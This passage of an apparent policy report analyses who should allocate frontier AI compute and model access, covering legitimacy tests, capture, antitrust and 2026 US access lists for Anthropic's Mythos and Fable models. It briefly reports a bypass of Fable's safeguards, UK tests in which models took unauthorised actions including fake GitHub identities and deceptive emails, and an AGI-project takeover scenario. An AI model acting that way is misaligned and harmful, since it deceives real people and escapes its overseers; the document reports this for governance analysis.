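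4. **Published criteria.** Applicants must be able to predict roughly how the steward will decide, and outsiders must be able to see when it makes an exception. Bank regulators pass when they decide how much extra capital to require during a credit boom. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes how they start from a public measure of how fast credit is outgrowing the economy. They keep the final say but have to address the measure publicly. The International Monetary Fund failed in the 1990s. It had lending standards, but Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that it relaxed them for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

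5. **Appeal and removal.** The losers need an independent body that can overturn a decision, and somebody must be able to dismiss the people who made it. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the 1950s, passed. Its High Authority could ration coal and steel in a serious shortage, but companies and governments could challenge it in court, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. The UN Security Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists failed when Buchanan and Keohane wrote. Sanctions froze the assets of people on the lists, who had no independent body to appeal to. The Council created the post of ombudsperson only in 2009.

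6. **Acceptance by those who lose out.** Losers don't have to like the result, but they have to go on accepting the steward's authority. Switzerland passes, since its linguistic and religious minorities accept majority rule. Scharpf contrasts it with Belgium and the former Czechoslovakia, where similar divisions seem to have undermined it. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, failed in a less obvious way before the euro. Its interest rates had democratic authority in Germany, but they could also raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. A national AI steward would have the same problem with every country that depends on its chips.

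The sixth test is the hardest to check. A country with no other supplier may sign whatever terms the steward offers, so a signature is weak evidence of acceptance. It would be better evidence if parties that lose decisions kept using the appeals process and stayed in the arrangement when they could manage without it. A steward can also earn some acceptance by explaining its decisions and treating everyone neutrally. In the research Abiri reviews, people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities do both.

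For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of their main criteria it meets, and they compare it with the available alternatives. The six tests work the same way, except that a body must control something scarce to act as a steward, however well it does on the other five.

### Strong enough to restrain, strong enough to dominate

The third test is in tension with the others. To restrain the largest AI companies, a steward needs power over chips or models that those companies cannot escape, and it could use that power for its own ends. Governments have long posed a similar problem. Weingast (1992), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that thriving markets need a state with strong limits on its ability to confiscate wealth. He credits federalism, which divides power between levels of government, with helping to provide those limits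 in England and the United States.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the most extreme version of the danger. Suppose one project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The project's governing board decides whose instructions and values the AI follows. If the AI then improves very quickly, the project could gain such a large advantage that no outside government or army could check it. Its board would in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned that. The argument holds only if progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and Forethought does not claim to know that it will be.

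*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises the worry that if an American project succeeded in building superintelligence, liberal democracy would rely on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western efforts into one would be bad because it would concentrate power.

A steward could do a lot of harm without ruling the world. Mehta warns that an agency collecting AI companies' safety reports could use them for surveillance, demand back doors into models, or punish companies that fell out of political favour. Honest mistakes would also matter more. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that too much centralisation creates a single point of failure, and a crisis of legitimacy when the central authority gets something wrong.

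A weak steward avoids these dangers, but companies can ignore it. Safeguards often cause this weakness, as Scharpf explains, because every additional court, chamber or member that can block a decision makes both abuse and useful action harder. British governments face few such obstacles and can respond quickly, while German governments face many and find reform very difficult. Delay would be especially harmful in AI. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured, the length of task that models can manage grows about tenfold in a year, so a steward that took a year to agree on an allocation would be dividing resources according to out-of-date needs.

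The dilemma is less severe if the steward can withhold chips but has none of its own. An agency that only approved chip shipments could still hold back a leading developer or favour a friend, but unlike a steward that ran data centres or trained models, it could not become the strongest developer itself.

### Whether public control only moves the risk

Capture is control of a public body by the interests it is meant to oversee or serve. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it as a tendency for regulation to reflect the preferences of concentrated industries over time. It considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without bribery, since an agency that relies on companies to explain their technology will tend to adopt their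 view of it.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues more broadly that the usual remedies for concentrated AI each move the risk of capture elsewhere "rather than escaping it". These remedies are open-weight models, computing on local devices, public-compute cooperatives and national AI programmes, and only the last two involve public bodies. In a cooperative, power passes from investors to whoever designs the allocation rules. National programmes tend to fall under the influence of favoured domestic suppliers.

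Suppose a public computing centre ranks applicants by the largest model they have already trained. Established developers would win every time, even though the rule looks like a sensible check of competence and everyone applies it honestly.

Lovén argues the point without testing it on data. "Relocating" a risk can also change its size and how easily people can correct the damage. If a public agency publishes a biased rule, the people it disadvantages can challenge it in court and vote for politicians who will change it. They could do much less about a cloud company that quietly gave its own researchers the best chips. The public agency loses this advantage if it decides in secret or can't operate without one company.

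Lovén also accepts that some combinations could work, such as a cooperative required to offer open-weight models, so that the people running it do not control access to a closed one. The claim is a good reason not to assume that public bodies are neutral, but it does not rule out that they are better than private ones.

Private oversight has this problem too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours it partly because private organisations operate across borders more easily than governments do. But an overseer that needs companies' cooperation or fees has reason to please them, and voters cannot remove it.

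### Remedies and where they fail

**Divided keys.** One way to limit a steward is to require several independent keyholders, such as countries or agencies, to approve each important decision. Suppose each keyholder has a 20% chance of serving an outside interest, and any that do will approve abuses and block legitimate decisions.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes through | Chance that a legitimate decision fails |
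|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve cuts the risks of abuse and paralysis from 20% each to about 6%, so dividing power can reduce the risk of capture as well as move it. Requiring all five makes abuse very unlikely but usually paralyses the steward. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If all five rely on the same company or powerful ally, they will probably fail together, and the risk goes back to 20%.

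Dividing power can also separate it from expertise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that government institutes can collaborate more easily with companies if other agencies do the regulating. But the rules could be technically sounder if the institutes also did the regulating.

**Rotating control.** If the members of a steward take turns leading it, none of them can keep control for long. But rotation also gives unsuitable members a turn. Libya chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights because the position rotated among regions and it was Africa's turn to nominate. In AI, a single one-year term might be long enough for the member in charge to help its own companies gain a decisive lead. The permanent staff would also know more than each new leader, so companies could concentrate on influencing the staff.

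**Expiry dates.** Mehta proposes that the steward's powers should lapse unless the legislature renews them. Forethought would place an AGI project under an interim agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. If the powers lapse when nobody can agree by the deadline, the leading companies can end them by stalling, but if the powers continue by default, the steward can keep them by stalling. A steward with the kind of advantage that Forethought fears could also ignore the date.

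**Outside audit.** Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it. In both cases, outsiders can reasonably assume the worst. But the auditor's access limits how good an audit can be. In Mehta's illustrative scoring system for tests of AI models, an hour of testing with ordinary user access counts as only 0.2 hours with full access to the parameters.

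Experience with banks shows that firms also game whatever auditors measure. Banks chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models so that they could hold less capital. International regulators responded with a floor, which limits this gaming but doesn't end it. The risk-weighted assets a bank uses must be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

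Even a perfect audit only provides information. According to Buchanan and Keohane, accountability also requires standards and somebody who can impose a penalty, and it matters who holds that power. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

**User self-government.** The people who use a resource can sometimes manage it themselves. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries, and identified eight features that they tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies these to AI:

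- clear boundaries around the resource and its community of users
- rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they contribute
- a say for members in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the members
- penalties that start small
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- governments that respect the community's right to organise
- several layers of organisation for large systems

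Lovén doubts that principles that rely on easy monitoring will transfer well to AI. Farmers who share a canal can often see when a neighbour takes too much water, but AI users cannot see what others are running in a distant data centre. Most users also own no chips, so they could govern a machine that a government had paid for but could not make Google or Amazon share their machines. Existing members would have a reason to keep newcomers out, since every new member would reduce their share.

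### Acting before anyone has shown harm

Some people would object to even a well-designed steward because they think nobody should take resources from successful companies before showing that they have done harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) partly supports this view. It argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Forecasts of AI progress have also been unreliable, and a government that can act on forecasts alone could use them as an excuse to punish companies it dislikes.

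If applied generally, though, the objection would rule out many laws that people already accept. US law prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and regulators make banks hold capital before they lose any money. In these cases, prevention is easier than repair. Mehta thinks AI may offer even less chance of repair than banking. A central bank can flood the financial system with money in a crisis, but no comparable remedy exists once a misaligned AI system has spread. An entrenched lead would, by definition, also be hard to undo.

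While a government waits for more evidence, companies keep dividing up chips and model access according to money, contracts and their own interests, and those who get the most may become harder to catch up with. Doing nothing is therefore an alternative to a steward and has to meet the same standard. Forethought expects that if a private company were about to build AGI first, its government would step in anyway, but hastily and without involving other countries.

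This reply shows that waiting has downsides, but it does not show that any particular intervention would be better. On its own, it could justify almost any seizure of property. Scharpf's work suggests that the more a policy damages people's important interests, the stronger its justification has to be. If a government buys chips for newcomers, an ordinary budget vote may be enough. Forcing a company to sell access to its models on stated terms requires better evidence and a right of appeal. Confiscating its chips or models would require strong evidence that entrenchment was close, and a steward that did well on all six tests.

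A legislature could prepare for the harder cases by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger the stronger powers. Mehta proposes basing routine controls on recent trends and tightening them immediately if a model crosses a capability threshold the authorities have already announced. Companies could still hide their results or stop just short of the threshold, so the steward would need its own experts and enough access to measure the models itself.

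## Companies and the US government as gatekeepers

In 2026 AI companies and the US government had to decide who could use models that seemed too dangerous for general release. In April the companies chose the recipients themselves. By July the White House was influencing the choice and, according to some reports, controlling it. The companies and the government are the closest thing frontier AI has had to a steward, but neither was neutral. The companies were choosing among their own customers, suppliers and rivals, and the government used criteria it refused to publish.

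### The first access lists

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Apple and Nvidia were among the first partners, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. They were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

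In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic did not name the new members, and SecurityWeek could identify only those that announced their own participation, such as the telecoms company BT and the industrial group Hitachi.

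OpenAI set up a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Both companies often gave access to major business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought the government into the choice. It set out a voluntary procedure:

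1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Department of War, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

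The 30 days run before the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can keep their head start, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order also rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence for new models, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

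### The June shutdown

The industry's victory did not last. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. In the tests they described, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

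The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) contrasted the block with the order signed ten days earlier, which said the United States was not creating a licensing regime.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests), which stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

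OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June as well, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to do this, and that it had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI a green light for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

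### Gold Eagle and the disputed approvals

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order called for. Companies and agencies report flaws to the clearinghouse, which checks them, prevents duplicated scanning and decides which need fixing most urgently. It is in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

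On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. One source said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving recipients, and that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, calling all testing and meetings "voluntary" and saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

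There is little evidence that Gold Eagle chooses who receives model access. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes finding and patching flaws and does not mention model access. Other outlets that carried the claim, including Quartz (2026), were repeating CNBC's account.

The evidence that the government was influencing the lists in some way is much stronger, because it comes from the companies. Anthropic called the government's decision of 26 June an "approval", and it had legal force because the export controls were still in place. OpenAI faced only a request, but it came two weeks after the government had forced a rival's product off the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice created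 an involuntary approval system.

The government approved recipients of Mythos 5 in June and had a say over GPT-5.6. The evidence on whether it has approved each name on later lists is limited to anonymous sources and an official denial. Calling the scheme "voluntary" does not settle the question, since a company can be legally free to refuse and still have good reason to fear the consequences. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

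### What outsiders knew in September

The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to leading AI companies three days later, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the US government's framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then test them in secure environments, with detailed logs of who gains access. The developer's own employees might face limits on using the model during the review. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which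 earlier AI governance proposals have often neglected and which matters a great deal if AI speeds up AI research.

By September the public still did not know the threshold for covered models, the names of the trusted partners, or how an organisation could become one. The only stated purpose was the one in the order, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said a place on the list was perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

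On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts of the framework may have to stay secret, but warn that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to capture and could entrench those companies' models.

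Classifying the tests makes sense because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to hide its abilities. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish the criteria for trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

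Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. One of the unknowns he lists is whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Anthropic has since made its own system more open. Organisations can now apply for its latest restricted model through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The page does not mention government approval of individual applicants, but the government may have a say.

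### Two gatekeepers for one list

When a company and the government must both approve each partner, either can in principle stop the other from abusing the selection. Suppose, as in the earlier example of divided keys, that each independently has a 20% chance of serving an outside interest. An abuse then gets through only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but a legitimate applicant is rejected 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), because either party can block it.

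In practice, the companies and the government are not independent of each other. The government relies on the companies for models and technical advice, and the companies want contracts and light regulation. Both have reasons to favour large American firms. A joint list of who gets access could easily leave out a small foreign competitor that neither has much reason to defend, yet still appear to have passed two separate checks.

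The events of June are also hard to explain by regulatory capture alone. The industry apparently won a shorter review, but then one of its leading companies lost its best product for 19 days. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the new limits on access to "innocuous lab decisions and mad executive scrambles" rather than cunning or malice. If that is right, abuse is a less likely explanation for what happened in 2026, but improvised rules are also easier for a later official to abuse.

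### Who was left out

Foreigners lost the most in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the directive covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American, even though Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. A European bank or power company could therefore lose a defensive tool overnight because of a US government decision it had no say in.

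Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the government's August briefings. A large developer that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, but a small one that missed the briefings has to guess what the rules require.

Open-weight models are exempt for now, which spares their developers a month of review. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

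How much the public lost by being excluded depends on what it could use instead. For about nine weeks, from early April to 9 June, only list members could use a model of Mythos's general ability. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for task length, a nine-week lead means a model about 1.5 times as capable. The 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and its approval mean a difference of only about 8%. These are rough illustrations, since progress comes in jumps and not every member had a use for the extra ability.

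After June, the restricted version (Mythos) and the public version (Fable) were almost equally useful for most work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks. The public version is now less useful mainly in cybersecurity and some biology, where its safeguards intervene. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so the model could fail to help a hospital's security team with legitimate defensive work if the team had no special access.

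The current lists therefore entrench the leading developers less than they might seem to. A newcomer that wants help with AI research can pay to use Fable, although Anthropic's safeguards are also meant to stop rivals from training models on Fable's outputs. The spring list was more worrying because the Glasswing partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. If a future model is mainly valuable for AI research and its developer shares it only with companies like these, the strongest competitors would gain another advantage.

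### Whether restriction makes anyone safer

The argument for access lists is that a model's ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. Once a model finds a flaw, defenders have to write a patch, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker only has to use the flaw before the patch is installed. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of the worst flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

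Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. There is also outside evidence that such models can do harm. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

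These results are a good reason to keep the safeguards on for the public. They are a weaker reason to use access lists, because list members receive the version with fewer safeguards. Vetting can keep criminals off the list, but it does not stop the model from misbehaving at a trustworthy company.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues instead that restricting access to models works only briefly, because other developers soon catch up, and meanwhile concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It also warns that a government that can withhold models for safety can do so to punish a company it dislikes, and that other countries may respond to restrictions by adopting Chinese models. It recommends putting more effort into patching, stronger infrastructure and open models, which many independent developers can check for flaws.

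The Stimson Center is probably right that restricting access gives defenders only limited time. It cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a similar gap in cybersecurity. By that estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview in late 2026. An access list helps only if defenders fix the important flaws before then.

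Few of the flaws found through Glasswing have been fixed so far. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This means about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and the ledger may lag behind repairs, but the figures support the Stimson Center's view that patching is the bottleneck.

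The Stimson Center's claim that restriction takes money and attention away from defence is less convincing. The center cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's cybersecurity agency. The cut would weaken defence, but nothing suggests that access lists caused it. A government can also restrict a model and strengthen defences at the same time. The June order also required a clearinghouse for patching, which opened two weeks after the Stimson Center's article appeared.

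The June directive looks hard to justify on the evidence Anthropic has published. The company found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities Fable had found in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was switched off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had other information. But the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the change.

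The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because both positions are compatible with a short head start for defenders that ends on a fixed date. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. Anthropic first said that no existing safeguards were sufficient, but released a safeguarded public version after about nine weeks, according to Axios. The June order provides for a head start but doesn't set a date for it to end.

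### Why the companies cannot agree on shares

If the government is a poor gatekeeper, the leading companies might try to share out compute and access themselves. They could agree on how much compute each may use for training, or set aside part of their capacity for newcomers. US antitrust law makes this risky for them, whatever their motives.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal without asking whether they did harm. AI companies use compute to produce their services, so a deal that capped each company's compute would probably limit output and raise prices, and would look much like a cartel. Violations can be crimes, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

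Under US antitrust law, a worthy purpose is not a defence for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would face the same objection.

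Informal encouragement from officials wouldn't protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices said the government had known and approved. The Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a specific procedure for obtaining it. A voluntary framework that the White House privately agrees with companies is therefore a poor basis for dividing up a market.

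On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

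The subscribers may well lose, because plaintiffs need facts that point to an agreement, and competitors can hold the same opinion, and even act alike, without agreeing to anything. But a signed contract dividing up compute would give future plaintiffs that evidence.

Each company can still usually choose its own customers, which allows Anthropic to run Glasswing and OpenAI to run Daybreak. If they agreed on a common list and jointly refused to supply everyone else, they could face a claim of running a boycott. Technical cooperation is usually safer. For example, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards), which would help them compare risks without deciding whom to supply.

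A general antitrust exemption for AI companies would remove the legal risk, but also some of the protection that newcomers now have. If four leading developers negotiated over shares of compute, they would have strong reason to keep most of it for themselves and exclude other companies. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

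US law already offers a middle way. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow the terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. These agreements require government supervision and a review of their effects on competition. Nobody has used one to share out AI compute, and doing so would not solve the government's existing neutrality problems.

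### The regulators before Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace the present arrangement with a regulator with its own legal powers. Representative Lori Trahan has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares her proposal with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none had become law by 4 December.

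- **The FRONTIER Act**, Trahan's bill, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Any of these regulators would have a clearer mandate than the White House has now, because Congress would have defined its job. But a regulator with the power to block models could stop every dangerous release and still leave each developer free to choose its early customers. To become a steward, it would need authority to set terms for access or divide up compute, and granting that authority is not the main purpose of any of the three bills.

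The MONITOR Act comes closest, because an agency that approves releases could attach conditions to them. The agency could, for example, require a developer to offer a restricted model to any hospital that meets a published security standard. But the approval process could also protect incumbents if it became so expensive that only the largest developers could afford it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that period. Congress could shorten the delay, but a new agency would still need time to hire people who understand the models.

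The choice of department also matters. The Commerce Department issued the June directive, but part of its job is to promote American business, so a regulator there would need protection from the secretary's other priorities. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to make such restrictions temporary, require disclosure and court review, and possibly give itself the power to overrule them.

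### How companies and government score

Under the six tests for a steward, the government does better than the companies on its mandate but worse on published criteria. Both fail the test of having no stake in the outcome.

| Test | AI companies | US government, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful mandate | Fail: no public authority gave them the job | Partial: an elected president and export-control law, but no law about choosing recipients |
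| No stake in who wins | Fail: recipients include customers, suppliers and rivals | Fail: it buys AI, wants American dominance and is in a legal fight with Anthropic |
| Real control over something scarce | Pass for their own closed models, until others catch up | Pass for American closed models, weak for open-weight and Chinese ones |
| Published criteria | Partial: Anthropic publishes how to apply, but not a full list of members | Fail: the framework is secret |
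| Appeal and removal | Fail: no known independent appeal | Partial: voters can remove the president, but rejected applicants have few remedies |
| Acceptance by those who lose out | Unclear | Fail so far |

The government favours its own country, as its voters expect, but it also fails on neutrality within the American market, where it has interests of its own. The Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The two sides are fighting over that in court. The June directive may have been an honest response to a security report, but a company in a dispute with the government cannot be confident of that when the criteria are secret.

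The Center for American Progress imagines worse cases, such as an administration that gives its own party early access before an election and refuses the other party. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that under the present rules nobody outside the government would find out if it did.

The law also makes appeals weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls, exempts the department's decisions under it from the ordinary process of court review. A company could still argue that a directive violated the Constitution or went beyond the law, but a final judgment would take months, and Fable's absence lasted only 19 days.

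The companies' control lasts only while their models are ahead. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC reports had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Neither Anthropic nor the White House could limit access to that model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded that other countries "won't play by our rules" and that the United States could lose the race if it restricted itself.

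The government has lost the most ground on the test of acceptance. The large companies agreed to the framework, but after June they had reason to agree whatever they thought of it. Smaller developers and the coalition of 28 groups object mainly to the secrecy, which the government could fix by publishing its rules. Foreign users have a deeper complaint, that they had no say in electing the president who cut them off and would have none over a new regulator in the Commerce Department, however open its procedures.

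## The United Nations, China's new organisation and a proposed AI agency

An international steward could give a vote to countries that had no say in the American decision that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June. But it could share out compute only if the countries that host the chips gave it some power over those chips, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China.

The United Nations (UN) includes almost every country but controls no chips. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, offers poorer countries training and cooperation, but no stated amount of compute. An agency that could withhold chips from countries with inadequate AI rules would have real power, but it has only been proposed so far.

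### What the UN's AI bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution 79/325 limits both to non-military uses. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They review existing research and write one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

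Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, chair the panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined them at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) to launch the panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report's main warning, according to the United Nations (2026), is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also concluded that people will not share fairly in AI's benefits unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation, as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

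Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs presented the findings as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody develops AI. The findings could help a small country without its own experts check what companies tell it. However, the UN panel cannot demand data, so it would need companies' permission, as METR did to study Anthropic's internal models.

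The Global Dialogue has even less power. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views there, and the co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules or give anyone money or chips. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) points out that none of the UN's current AI initiatives can produce binding law, and that governments are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

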